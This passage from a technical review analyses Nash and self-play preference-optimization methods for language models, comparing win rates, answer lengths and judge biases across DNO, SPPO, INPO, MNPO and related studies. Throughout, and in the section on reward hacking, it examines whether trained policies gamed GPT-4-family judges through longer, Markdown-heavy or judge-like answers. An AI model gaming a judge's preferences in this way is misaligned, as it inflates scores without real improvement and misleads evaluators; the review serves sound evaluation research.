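The paper's abstract presents this as a 26-point gain, from 7% to 33%, even after controlling for length. But the 7% is the raw starting score, while the 33% is the LC final score. The caption of the paper's results table gives the gain on each metric separately, as 27.4 points raw and 22.3 points LC.

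Round one is the clearest case of an improvement that disappears when length is controlled for. Answers more than doubled in length, and the raw win rate rose by 3.7 points, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 1.8 points and the MT-Bench score also fell.

Length exploitation looks much less likely in the later rounds. From round one to round six, the raw win rate rose by 23.7 points, 87% of the total raw gain, while average length fell by 4%. Longer answers may have kept any bonus they earned in round one, but a constant bonus can't explain the rise. The policy must have learned something else that GPT-4 Turbo prefers, whether better content or a more appealing style.

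The LC scores in the last rounds are harder to interpret. AlpacaEval deducted 4.9 points for length from the round-three score but only 1.3 from the round-six score, although the round-six answers were longer. In log-odds, the estimated effect of length shrank by 78%. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts may have come to depend less on length. Alternatively, if most answers were by then longer than the baseline's, the lack of positivity may have distorted the estimate. Over the same three rounds, the LC win rate rose by 11.2 points, and the raw win rate, which doesn't depend on this estimate, rose by 7.6.

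Little of this shows up in the MT-Bench scores. After six rounds the score was 6.97, up 0.09 from the start and below both the three-round run (7.48) and the model with two more passes of supervised training (7.13). The first-turn score fell from 7.72 to 7.28, while the second-turn score rose. Rosset and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, trust AlpacaEval more because it has more prompts, but more prompts don't remove a judge's bias.

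The paper also describes how errors can build up. Each round trains on answers from the previous one, so an error in the ratings carries forward and can only be fixed by returning to the round that introduced it. This is expensive because GPT-4 ratings cost about $34,000 per round.

### Math scores fell

Rosset and colleagues expected no decline on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the average rose from 65.2% to 67.5% in the three-round run. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose by 11.7 points. GSM8K, the grade-school math test, fell by 9.3 points, from 63.5% to 54.2%, which is far too large a drop to be sampling error. Two thirds of that drop came in the first round, when length spiked.

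Other studies suggest that length may not fully explain the fall, despite the timing. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) penalized length during training, and GSM8K accuracy still fell from 73.7% after its first round to 65.8% after its third. *SimPO* (2024) compared many preference-training methods and found GSM8K the most volatile of the tests it used. Part of a drop may also not reflect lost ability. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) traces a similar drop in a Mistral-7B model partly to the test's strict answer format and partly to the removal of difficult examples from the training data.

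A decline isn't inevitable, because *LSC-DPO* reports no loss on GSM8K for either model family it trained. Whatever its cause, the decline in DNO wasn't reflected in AlpacaEval, where the win rate more than tripled while the model got worse at producing correct answers to math problems in the required form.

### An independent re-implementation

In November 2026, Austin Tsai and colleagues at the software company Synopsys published *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, to their knowledge the first independent test of practical DNO. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024 on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 Turbo in every role, writing the teacher answers, rating the candidates, judging the benchmark and serving as the main opponent.

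| | Llama raw | Llama LC | Llama length | Mistral raw | Mistral LC | Mistral length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35.51 | 31.71 | 2,237 | 5.47 | 6.77 | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 43.04 | 39.01 | 3,281 | 10.64 | 9.94 | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 44.66 | 41.57 | 3,626 | 13.45 | 13.62 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 48.26 | 45.32 | 3,786 | 18.53 | 18.44 | 7,506 |

The gains are similar to those of the original three-round run, so DNO's benchmark results don't depend on one starting model. Both win rates rose in every round for both models. The trained Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters, but Tsai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the smaller model is better.

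The length figures are less reassuring. Mistral's answers ended up more than five times as long as at the start, and there was no spike followed by a decline here. A few extremely long answers inflated Llama's average length. Its median was 2,796 characters, about 1,000 below the mean, and around 5% of its answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token generation limit.

Runaway answers may be part of the explanation for Mistral as well. After two rounds, its answers averaged 2,951 characters on the training prompts but 5,365 on AlpacaEval. Both the prompts and the sampling method differed. On AlpacaEval the model almost always chose the most probable next word, which can trap a small model in repetition. The original DNO treated highly repetitive answers as automatic losers, so the policy learned to avoid them. Tsai and colleagues instead dropped answers containing certain degenerate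 sequences before rating, which gave the policy no signal against them. They didn't test whether this matters.

Mistral's third round also raises doubts about what improved. Its answers grew by 40%, and its raw win rate against GPT-4o rose by 5.1 points. Against a second opponent, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the raw win rate fell by 2.3 points and the LC rate by 0.5. There was only one run, so this could be noise.

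The best evidence that DNO can raise win rates without longer answers comes from a variant that added supervised training before DNO. After two rounds, the Llama model's answers averaged 2,285 characters, almost the same as the original model's 2,237, while its raw win rate was 8.7 points higher and its LC rate 7.2 points higher. Over three rounds, the equivalent Mistral model's answers grew from about 1,800 characters after the supervised stage to 2,030, and its raw win rate rose from about 5% to 13%. GPT-4o clearly preferred these answers for something other than their average length, but it was both teacher and judge, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own.

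In the third round of that Llama variant, by contrast, average length almost doubled, to 4,342 characters. The raw win rate rose by only 0.9 points, but the LC rate rose by 6.0. The length correction, which is meant to remove the benefit of longer answers, therefore became more favorable to the model as its answers got longer.

### When the correction rewards long answers

The same pattern affects Tsai and colleagues' ablation experiments, which they ran on Llama, separately from the main runs.

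| Version | Raw | LC | LC minus raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 41.77 | 43.90 | +2.13 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 40.91 | 36.97 | −3.94 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 41.99 | 35.17 | −6.82 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer won | 38.62 | 37.98 | −0.64 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 41.61 | 35.00 | −6.61 | 2,489 |

Every change lowers the LC rate substantially. Removing the teacher's answers lowers it by 6.9 points and the raw rate by 0.9. Against the older GPT-4, the raw rate rises by 1.9 points while the LC rate drops by 14.1. The last row isn't quite a fair comparison, because that run started from the supervised model. Compared with a matching run, leaving out earlier pairs lowered the LC rate by 9.9 points and the raw rate by 3.5.

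The length correction accounts for nearly all of the effect that the teacher's answers have on the LC score. It adds 2.1 points to the full version and subtracts 3.9 from the version without the teacher's answers. The two versions with the longest answers have the most favorable corrections in the table. If the judge prefers long answers and the regression measures that preference properly, versions with longer answers should generally have less favorable corrections.

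Runaway answers could produce this result. Suppose that most of a model's answers are of reasonable length and do fairly well, but a few run on until they hit the length limit and lose. Because the model's longest answers tend to lose, the regression would estimate that length lowers its win rate, and so would predict a higher win rate at equal length. This is the reverse of the truncation attack that Dubois and colleagues tested, except that a defect in the model would raise its LC score without any attempt to game the benchmark.

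A few very long answers can also hide a length effect by inflating the standard deviation that AlpacaEval uses to scale length differences. If the standard deviation were 6,000 characters, an answer 1,000 characters longer than the opponent's would have a length value of only 0.16. To register an ordinary preference for longer answers, the regression would then need a large coefficient, which its penalty discourages. This may be why the correction removed only 0.1 points from Mistral's final score despite its 7,506-character answers.

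*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* reports that iterative DPO without a length penalty produced answers of about 5,600 characters by the third round, with meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning. Length control (LC) greatly lowered the win rate there, but barely changed it in Direct Nash Optimization, where the answers were even longer. Although the two studies used different models and judges, this inconsistency makes the LC correction a poor basis for deciding how much of a gain is due to length.

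Some comparisons in the re-implementation are more robust. Tsai and colleagues varied the number of answers the policy wrote per prompt. The version with three answers had a raw win rate of 41.4% at 2,700 characters, and the full version, with five, had 41.8% at 5,324. Nearly doubling the length therefore brought almost no benefit, even before any correction for length. The teacher's answers may still help, but these results don't establish that.

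### Reward hacking, or just longer answers?

Tsai and colleagues say the growth in length is the pattern reward hacking would produce but doesn't demonstrate reward hacking by itself. Demonstrating it would require showing that the extra text makes the judge prefer the answers without improving them. Longer answers could instead contain more useful information, which would also raise both win rates.

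Length may also have grown without the oracle rewarding it. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that ordinary DPO lengthens answers considerably across a range of settings. In the re-implementation, one version trained Llama only on pairs in which GPT-4o's answer beat the model's own. GPT-4o's answers were shorter than Llama's on average from the first round, yet Llama's answers more than doubled in length, to 4,802 characters. The pairs that passed the filter might not match the overall average, but the growth is hard to explain by an oracle's preference for length.

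Several missing measurements would help separate these explanations. Tsai and colleagues didn't compare answers of matched length, which they say would make it possible to test the claim that the answers are more informative. They didn't check how many of Mistral's answers hit the generation limit or whether the LC regression works for answers this long. They used no human raters and no judge from outside the GPT family. They also ran no standard tests of ability, so it's unknown whether math scores fell here as they did in the original.

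They ran each configuration only once. The main Llama run and the full version in the table above follow the same basic procedure with somewhat different settings, yet their average lengths differ by more than 1,500 characters and their raw win rates by 6.5 points, which is larger than the effect of any change in the table. The learning rate mattered about as much, with win rates against the older GPT-4 differing by 5 to 10 points between the two values they tried. They chose between these values after the first round and warn that the reported scores are somewhat optimistic if they used the benchmark itself to choose.

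## Does the Nash objective add anything beyond repeated training against a judge?

The published comparisons give little reason to think that the Nash objective adds anything beyond repeated training against a judge. In the clearest test, a Nash method keeps most of its lead over iterative DPO when the oracle is an ordinary reward model, whose preferences can't be cyclic. The other large gains come with a new loss or a new penalty, either of which could raise win rates without the Nash objective.

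### Four explanations for a gain

A Nash method usually differs from the original DPO by training on fresh samples from the latest policy, often with a better oracle, using a different loss, and aiming for an equilibrium instead of the highest reward. Only the equilibrium is specific to game theory. To isolate its effect, a comparison has to use the same starting model, prompts, oracle, sampling and number of updates for every method, and tune each a similar amount. It should also match answer lengths, or at least report them, because the length-controlled (LC) win rate may not correct for length accurately.

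Four papers allow a partial check. Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with iterative DPO and SPPO. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* introduced MNPO, which uses several opponents instead of one, and also tested SimPO, which uses none. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) added penalties to SPPO, and *S-SPPO* changed SPPO's training targets.

| Comparison | Oracle | Can its preferences cycle? | Same prompts and rounds? | Answer length in characters |
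|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO and iterative DPO | Reward model | No | Yes | Not reported |
| INPO and iterative DPO | Preference model | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| MNPO and DPO | ArmoRM, a reward model | No | Doubtful, since DPO is an offline method | Not reported |
| RSPO and SPPO (Mistral-7B) | PairRM | Yes | Yes | 2,286 and 2,163 |
| S-SPPO and SPPO (Mistral-7B) | PairRM | Yes | Yes | 2,326 and 2,294 |

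Fresh samples account for a good part of the gains. Tang and colleagues repeated SPPO's training on Mistral-7B and continued for nine rounds. The first round raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 26.4%, which is 77% of the run's largest total gain. In that round the opponent was still the starting model, so the policy had learned only from its own best and worst answers.

The LC rate peaked at 29.2% in round three and fell to 24.5% by round nine, while average length grew from 2,051 to 3,402 characters. The raw win rate peaked at 31.0% in round six. If the equilibrium under PairRM were the reason for SPPO's gains, more rounds should have helped, at least until the policy reached it. Training towards the equilibrium for longer made the model worse, although this doesn't prove that the equilibrium itself is bad, because real updates only approximate the theory.

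Sampling from the latest policy also misses good answers that the policy almost never writes. Such an answer won't be among the five or eight samples, so the oracle never compares it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that the standard iterative method's total shortfall can grow exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. The game doesn't supply the needed exploration by itself, so their remedy adds a term resembling supervised training and uses an adversarial policy to search for informative answers.

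### INPO with an oracle that cannot cycle

Zhang and colleagues trained a supervised version of Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using two oracles: a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Method | Oracle | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
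| INPO, no KL penalty | Reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO, no KL penalty | Preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO's best result, 42.6%, is 14.1 points above iterative DPO with the same oracle. With the reward model, the lead is 9.3 points, or two thirds as large. A reward model's preferences contain no cycles, so INPO's ability to handle cycles can't explain those 9.3 points.

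The version without a KL penalty is stronger evidence that the gains don't come from the Nash objective. With the reward model as oracle, its Nash target is the same as maximizing reward, yet it still beat iterative DPO by 7.1 points. That difference must come from the loss, the regularization or the tuning.

Cyclic preferences or a more accurate oracle could account for the remaining third of the lead. On Arena-Hard, however, DPO gained more than INPO from replacing the reward model with the preference model (5.4 points versus 3.1). If INPO were better at using general preferences, it should have gained more than DPO on both benchmarks.

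INPO's loss shows what else changed:

loss = ( log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − log[m(y⁺)/m(y⁻)] − c )²

Here m is a blend of the previous policy and the original reference policy, and c is the target gap between winner and loser. Zhang and colleagues set c to 100 and gave the original reference a third of the weight in the blend. Replacing m with a fixed reference gives the IPO loss. DPO has no finite target, so it keeps widening the gap between winner and loser.

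The proof that this loss follows the game requires both answers in a pair to be random samples from the current policy. An answer that beats another 60% of the time would then win some of the training comparisons and lose others, and the best gap for that pair alone would be 20. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on the winner and loser of an eight-answer tournament, and only if the winner also beat the loser in a direct comparison. The target gap is therefore always 100, however narrowly the oracle prefers the winner. This may work well in practice, but it weakens the link between the score and the theory.

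The size of INPO's lead also depends on the starting model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training. When training started from this model, INPO reached 41.8%, SPPO 39.2% and iterative DPO 35.4%. INPO's lead over iterative DPO was less than half as large as before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier training left less room for improvement.

Tuning could account for some of INPO's lead, because Zhang and colleagues tried five values of its main setting but took the configurations of DPO and SPPO from existing code. On six academic tests of the models trained with the preference model, INPO averaged 60.0% and iterative DPO 58.8%. Almost all of that gap came from TruthfulQA and a test of following explicit instructions. On GSM8K, the math test, all three methods gained more than seven points and finished within half a point of one another, so training on newly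 generated, judged answers helped there but the choice of loss barely mattered.

### More players or more reference policies?

MNPO's theory describes a game with any number of players, but in the main version the current policy generates both answers in each pair. The additional players are earlier policies that generate no answers and appear only in the loss, where DPO has its reference policy. The paper classifies SimPO as having one player, DPO two and INPO three, so the number of players is the number of reference policies plus one.

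The base model was Gemma-2-9B-it and the evaluation judge was GPT-5-mini, a newer model than AlpacaEval's usual one.

| Method | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| SimPO | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the five trained models are within three points of one another. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored below the starting model. MNPO's four-point lead over INPO on Arena-Hard is larger, but that score is not corrected for length.

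Because the oracle was a reward model, none of these differences can come from learning cyclic preferences. In an ablation, MNPO's LC rate was 53.3% with one player, 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. This suggests that most of the gain came from adding a second reference policy, which makes the update more conservative. MNPO can also train on the size of the reward difference between two answers, which DPO discards.

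The ranking held up under three judges, but the margins did not. The table gives the mean LC rate over three runs.

| Judge | Start | DPO | INPO | MNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 |

MNPO leads INPO by nearly five points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but by about one with GPT-5-mini. INPO leads DPO by one point with GPT-4 Turbo and by up to almost four with other judges. A single judge's margin is therefore a poor measure of how much better one loss is than another.

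The oracle mattered at least as much. In another version of MNPO, where each player had its own reward model, LC rates ranged from 56.0% to 59.6%, a wider spread than the gap between DPO and the main version. This version has no convergence guarantee, because players with different oracles are no longer playing a zero-sum game, but it produced the highest score in the study.

MNPO solved one of the 30 problems on the AIME 2024 math competition, a score of 3.3%. The paper presents this nonzero result as evidence of superior mathematical reasoning.

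### Regularizing SPPO

RSPO provides the cleanest comparison of losses, because it keeps SPPO's prompts, oracle and sampling and adds one term:

RSPO loss = SPPO loss + λ × distance from the reference policy

Tang and colleagues tried several distances. Reverse KL, the usual choice in RLHF, penalizes the policy for writing answers that the reference policy considers unlikely. Forward KL penalizes it for rarely writing answers that the reference policy often writes. The chi-squared divergence is similar to reverse KL but penalizes the policy more heavily when an answer becomes far more probable than it was.

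On Mistral-7B, SPPO's length-controlled (LC) win rate after three rounds was 28.5%. It was 30.0% with a chi-squared penalty, 34.2% with reverse KL, and 35.4%, the headline figure, with a mixture of forward and reverse KL. With the mixture, the raw win rate rose by a similar amount, from 31.0% to 38.3%, and answers grew by only 6%, so length is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show the separate effects on length more fully.

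| Penalty added to SPPO | LC | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 2,066 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.01 | 36.8 | 1,998 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 36.6 | 1,948 |
| Reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 43.7 | 2,504 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 41.8 | 2,465 |

Forward KL reduced both answer length and win rate, while reverse KL increased both. On Gemma-2-2B, the best penalty added only 1.3 points, which is within sampling error, and the answers were slightly shorter.

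These gains are better evidence for the benefit of a penalty than for the benefit of a game. Tang and colleagues suggest that staying near the reference policy protects the model from errors in PairRM. Another of their results fits this explanation. When SPPO used a much larger preference model as the oracle, it did about as well without a penalty as RSPO did with PairRM. But PairRM scored RSPO's answers higher than SPPO's 57% of the time. If the penalty had only kept the policy from exploiting PairRM, it should have lowered that figure, so reverse KL apparently also made training more effective at its own objective.

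Tang and colleagues estimate reverse KL from the squared log-ratio between the new policy and the reference. In round one, the reference and the previous policy are the same model, so a penalty of 0.5 has the same effect as shrinking SPPO's target by a third. The LC win rates after that round were close, at 25.5% with the penalty and 24.8% without it. The gap opened in round two (32.3% with the penalty, 26.9% without), when the penalty began to pull the policy back towards the original model.

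There are two reasons to discount the 6.9-point gain on Mistral. First, Tang and colleagues chose the mixture of penalties to raise the LC rate, after seeing how each penalty affected AlpacaEval results, whereas Wu and colleagues had used PairRM to make the corresponding choice for SPPO. Second, a separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored RSPO and SPPO almost equally on held-out prompts (0.719 and 0.716 overall). It scored SPPO 0.010 above the Snorkel model, although those two differ by only 2.1 LC points on AlpacaEval.

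### A method without a game

SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the winning and losing answers:

loss = −log σ( β × log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − β × log π(y⁻)/|y⁻| − γ )

Here |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. The loss contains no opponent and no reference policy, and the standard version trains on a fixed set of pairs.

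On Mistral-7B, SimPO's LC rate is 32.1%, 3.6 points above SPPO's, and its answers are only 30 characters longer. RSPO scores 3.3 points higher than SimPO. But when Tang and colleagues used PairRM to compare RSPO with SimPO, each won 50% of the time, even though RSPO had gone through three rounds of self-play with PairRM as the judge and SimPO had used no self-play. Tang and colleagues took SimPO's AlpacaEval scores from earlier work, so the training set-ups may differ in other ways.

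In the MNPO comparison, SimPO was also within a point of SPPO and INPO on AlpacaEval, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 70.8% to 63.4%, a drop not seen with the other methods. The game methods may therefore preserve other abilities better, although the difference could equally be due to their reference policies, which SimPO lacks.

### How a loss can lengthen answers

Answers can get longer even when the judge isn't biased toward length. DPO uses an answer's total log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a certain style by 0.01 relative to the reference model. A 200-token answer in that style gains 2 and a 400-token answer gains 4, so the longer answer has twice the effect on the loss.

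DPO's loss doesn't favor length by itself, because it pushes long losing answers down just as strongly as it pushes long winning answers up. But if winners are slightly longer on average, training can easily widen the gap between winners and losers on many pairs at once by making the policy less likely to stop early. DPO's target gap is infinite, so nothing in the loss keeps answers from growing longer than those in the data.

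Length may also increase through answers that nobody compared. DPO can make both the winner and the loser less probable, and the lost probability has to go to other answers, some of which may be longer than either answer in the pair.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found that answers grew considerably longer under ordinary DPO, and proposed adding α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) to the gap inside the loss. This makes a pair with a longer winner look partly solved, so it has less influence on training. If α is 0.01 and the winner is 100 tokens longer, the pair's initial weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27. SimPO addresses the same problem by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length, though its Mistral answers were still about as long as those from three rounds of iterative DPO.

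Experiments with a fixed oracle suggest that the loss matters. When both methods used PairRM, the same prompts and the same starting model, IPO's final answers were 597 characters longer than SPPO's. In the Llama results above, the average length ranged from 1,948 to 2,504 characters when only the penalty changed. Reverse KL made answers longer even though it pulled the policy towards a model whose answers averaged 1,899 characters.

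None of this rules out judge bias, because the effects of the loss and the judge can compound. A judge's small preference for longer answers may lengthen them a lot under one loss and only a little under another.

### Do the oracles' preferences run in circles?

The case for a Nash policy over a reward-maximizing one rests largely on cyclic preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often language-model judges produce them. They took AlpacaEval answers from three models at a time and counted the prompts on which the judge's three verdicts fit no ranking. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

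| Strength of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Strongest clearly ahead, other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Weakest clearly behind, other two similar | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin flips would produce a cycle among three answers 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of winners are circular. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate is close to that. On more than 96% of prompts, its choice in at least one comparison depended on which answer came first. Noise and position bias therefore explain most of its cycles better than a coherent set of criteria does.

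GPT-4 Turbo's cycles are rarer, and position bias explains only part of them. Cycles became more common as its verdicts depended more on the order of the responses, and showing it both orders instead of a random one reduced them by 17% to 44%. But some cycles remained on prompts where order didn't change any verdict. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

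The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged the judge's preferences among 20 models over all prompts. Weaker inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

Self-play compares answers to individual prompts, where cycles occur. The answers also come from a single policy, so they are probably similar in quality, and cycles were most common between similar models. The 8.5% figure may therefore be closer than the 4% figure to what a Nash method faces. But a cycle affects the Nash policy only if it involves the best answers, and the policy shouldn't be trained to account for cycles that come from noise.

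These figures also come from evaluation judges, not from the oracles in the table at the start of this section. ArmoRM and INPO's reward model can't produce cycles. PairRM can, but its preferences among the eleven models in the SPPO study contained none. The empirical case for the Nash objective would be stronger with evidence that a Nash method's advantage is larger on prompts where its own oracle produces cycles.

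AlpacaEval is also a poor match for the Nash objective, because it tests a policy against only one opponent, while a Nash policy is supposed to win at least half of its comparisons with any opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A fairer test of the Nash objective would look for the opponent that does best against the trained policy. Tang and colleagues came closest to this by testing against three opponents with PairRM as the judge, and the strongest opponent was SimPO.

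### Confident verdicts on equivalent answers

*S-SPPO* corrects PairRM's confident verdicts between answers that mean almost the same, which can cause spurious cycles and which train the policy to tell such answers apart. The correction shrinks each win share towards one half:

corrected win share = 1/2 + (1 − S) × (win share − 1/2)

A separate embedding model measures S, the similarity in meaning between the winning and losing answers. If S is 0.9, a win share of 90% becomes 54%. A second term in the loss keeps the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart.

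The results below are from *S-SPPO*, which tested both methods with the same GPT-4 Turbo judge after three rounds of training.

| Model and method | LC | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 34.9 | 39.5 | 2,294 |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 36.1 | 40.3 | 2,326 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 44.8 | 46.8 | 2,128 |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 47.5 | 52.2 | 2,287 |

The improvement on Mistral is within sampling error. On Llama, the raw rate rose by 5.4 points and the LC rate by 2.7. In an ablation on Llama, correcting the win shares alone added 1.4 LC points and the second term alone added 0.4.

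S-SPPO's answers were longer than SPPO's for both models, although the correction should in principle also discourage padding, since a padded answer means nearly the same as the original. Either the added text changed the meaning enough to avoid the correction, or something else, such as the loss, made the answers longer.

The paper also argues that S-SPPO prevents a "severe performance collapse" in SPPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts. That collapse is a fall from 31.0 to 29.8 over two rounds. S-SPPO rose from 30.0 to 31.5 over the same rounds, finishing 1.7 points ahead.

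The choice of judge had a larger effect than the correction. SPPO's Mistral model had an LC rate of 28.5% in its original evaluation and 34.9% in this one, which used newly generated answers and a different GPT-4 judge. The model had no further training between the two evaluations, yet the 6.4-point difference is almost as large as RSPO's lead over SPPO.

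## Do the gains reflect style or resemblance to the judge?

Length control does not remove a judge's other biases. A judge may also favor headings and bullet points, or answers that resemble its own. Nobody seems to have measured how much either preference adds to the gains of a Nash or self-play method. Formatting could affect both Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and SPPO, but evidence from other kinds of training suggests that resemblance is a bigger worry for DNO, which trains on answers the judge wrote, than for SPPO, which uses only the judgments of an unrelated oracle.

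### How biases differ between judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models as judges between April and June 2025. The bias tests use pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it picks the other answer. Zero means no net preference, and 1 means the judge always picks the answer with the feature.

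- For position bias, the two answers are identical and the feature is coming first.
- For style bias, the answers have the same content, but one uses Markdown, the markup behind headings, lists and bold text, and the other is plain prose. Each judge saw 50 such pairs in both orders.
- For length bias, 50 pairs set a short answer, averaging 64 words, against a padded one averaging 178 words. The padding adds elaboration but no new facts.

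Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 182. A good judge should pick the longer one in these pairs.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Picked the complete answer | Picked Markdown (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% | 83% |
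| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% | 53% |

Position bias never exceeded 0.04. Soumik describes style bias as the largest bias in every model, although Llama's length bias is slightly larger.

Markdown might be easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the style pairs and picked Markdown 57% of the time. Two raters are too few to establish what readers want, and these two agreed only slightly more often than chance. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked Markdown 40 percentage points more often than they did, well beyond the 13-point margin of error.

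Scores near zero are weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs in 50, which chance could easily produce. GPT-4o's style score averages opposite preferences, +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. Its length score was −0.04 with a minimal prompt but +0.26 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same request lowered style bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude, so a prompt that reduces one bias can make another worse.

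### What this means for results from one GPT-4 judge

Most of the published self-play gains were measured with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and Soumik didn't test that model. GPT-4o's low scores don't show that GPT-4 Turbo would also score low, since an earlier GPT-4 judge on AlpacaEval favored lists more than people did.

A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't reveal such differences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it compared, all except Skywork, and warns that overall accuracy can hide the quirks of individual judges. In Soumik's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o matched human verdicts on MT-Bench almost equally often (65% or 66% of the time), yet their style scores range from 0.76 down to 0.10.

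A rough calculation shows how much formatting alone could raise a win rate. Suppose training makes a model use Markdown in an extra 20% of its answers without changing their content, and its opponent writes equally good answers in plain prose. If a tie counts as half a win, each of those answers gains half the style score on average. This raises the overall win rate by 7.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and by 1 point with GPT-4o. The effect would be smaller where one answer is clearly better, but 7.6 points is almost half of SPPO's length-controlled (LC) gain on Llama-3-8B. The main result tables for SPPO and DNO list average answer length but not the number of headings or lists, so readers can't tell whether formatting changed.

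Changing the judge can also change which method looks best. When *LSC-DPO* retested models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, their ranking differed substantially from the rankings in earlier reports, which had used GPT-4 Turbo.

The problem persists with newer judges, partly because their instructions often don't determine which answer should win. One answer may be more complete and the other more concise, with no rule about which matters more. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol 400 comparisons with such conflicts. In 29.8% of them, it failed to state the trade-off behind its verdict. A preference for length or formatting could decide such cases unnoticed.

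### Self-preference and real quality

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers over equally good ones from other sources. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to Llama 2's 70% of the time, and Llama 2 applied the same standard, Llama 2 would prefer its own 30% of the time, and the two figures would add up to 100%. The sum was higher for every pair of judges, so at least one judge in each pair was biased towards its own summaries.

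GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, self-preference increased as recognition improved. They regard this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To test this, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of capable models' self-preference was justified. However, strong models favored their own wrong answers more than weaker models favored theirs. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes a similar approach to open-ended questions, subtracting a "gold" judgment of each of the judge's answers from the score the judge gives it.

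Another confounder is that a judge that answered a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it, and might pick its own answer more or less at random. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often a judge picked its own answer when that answer was inferior, then swapped in another model's inferior answer to the same prompt and measured again. They count only the difference as self-preference. They did this on AlpacaEval prompts, where three other language models decided by majority which answer was inferior.

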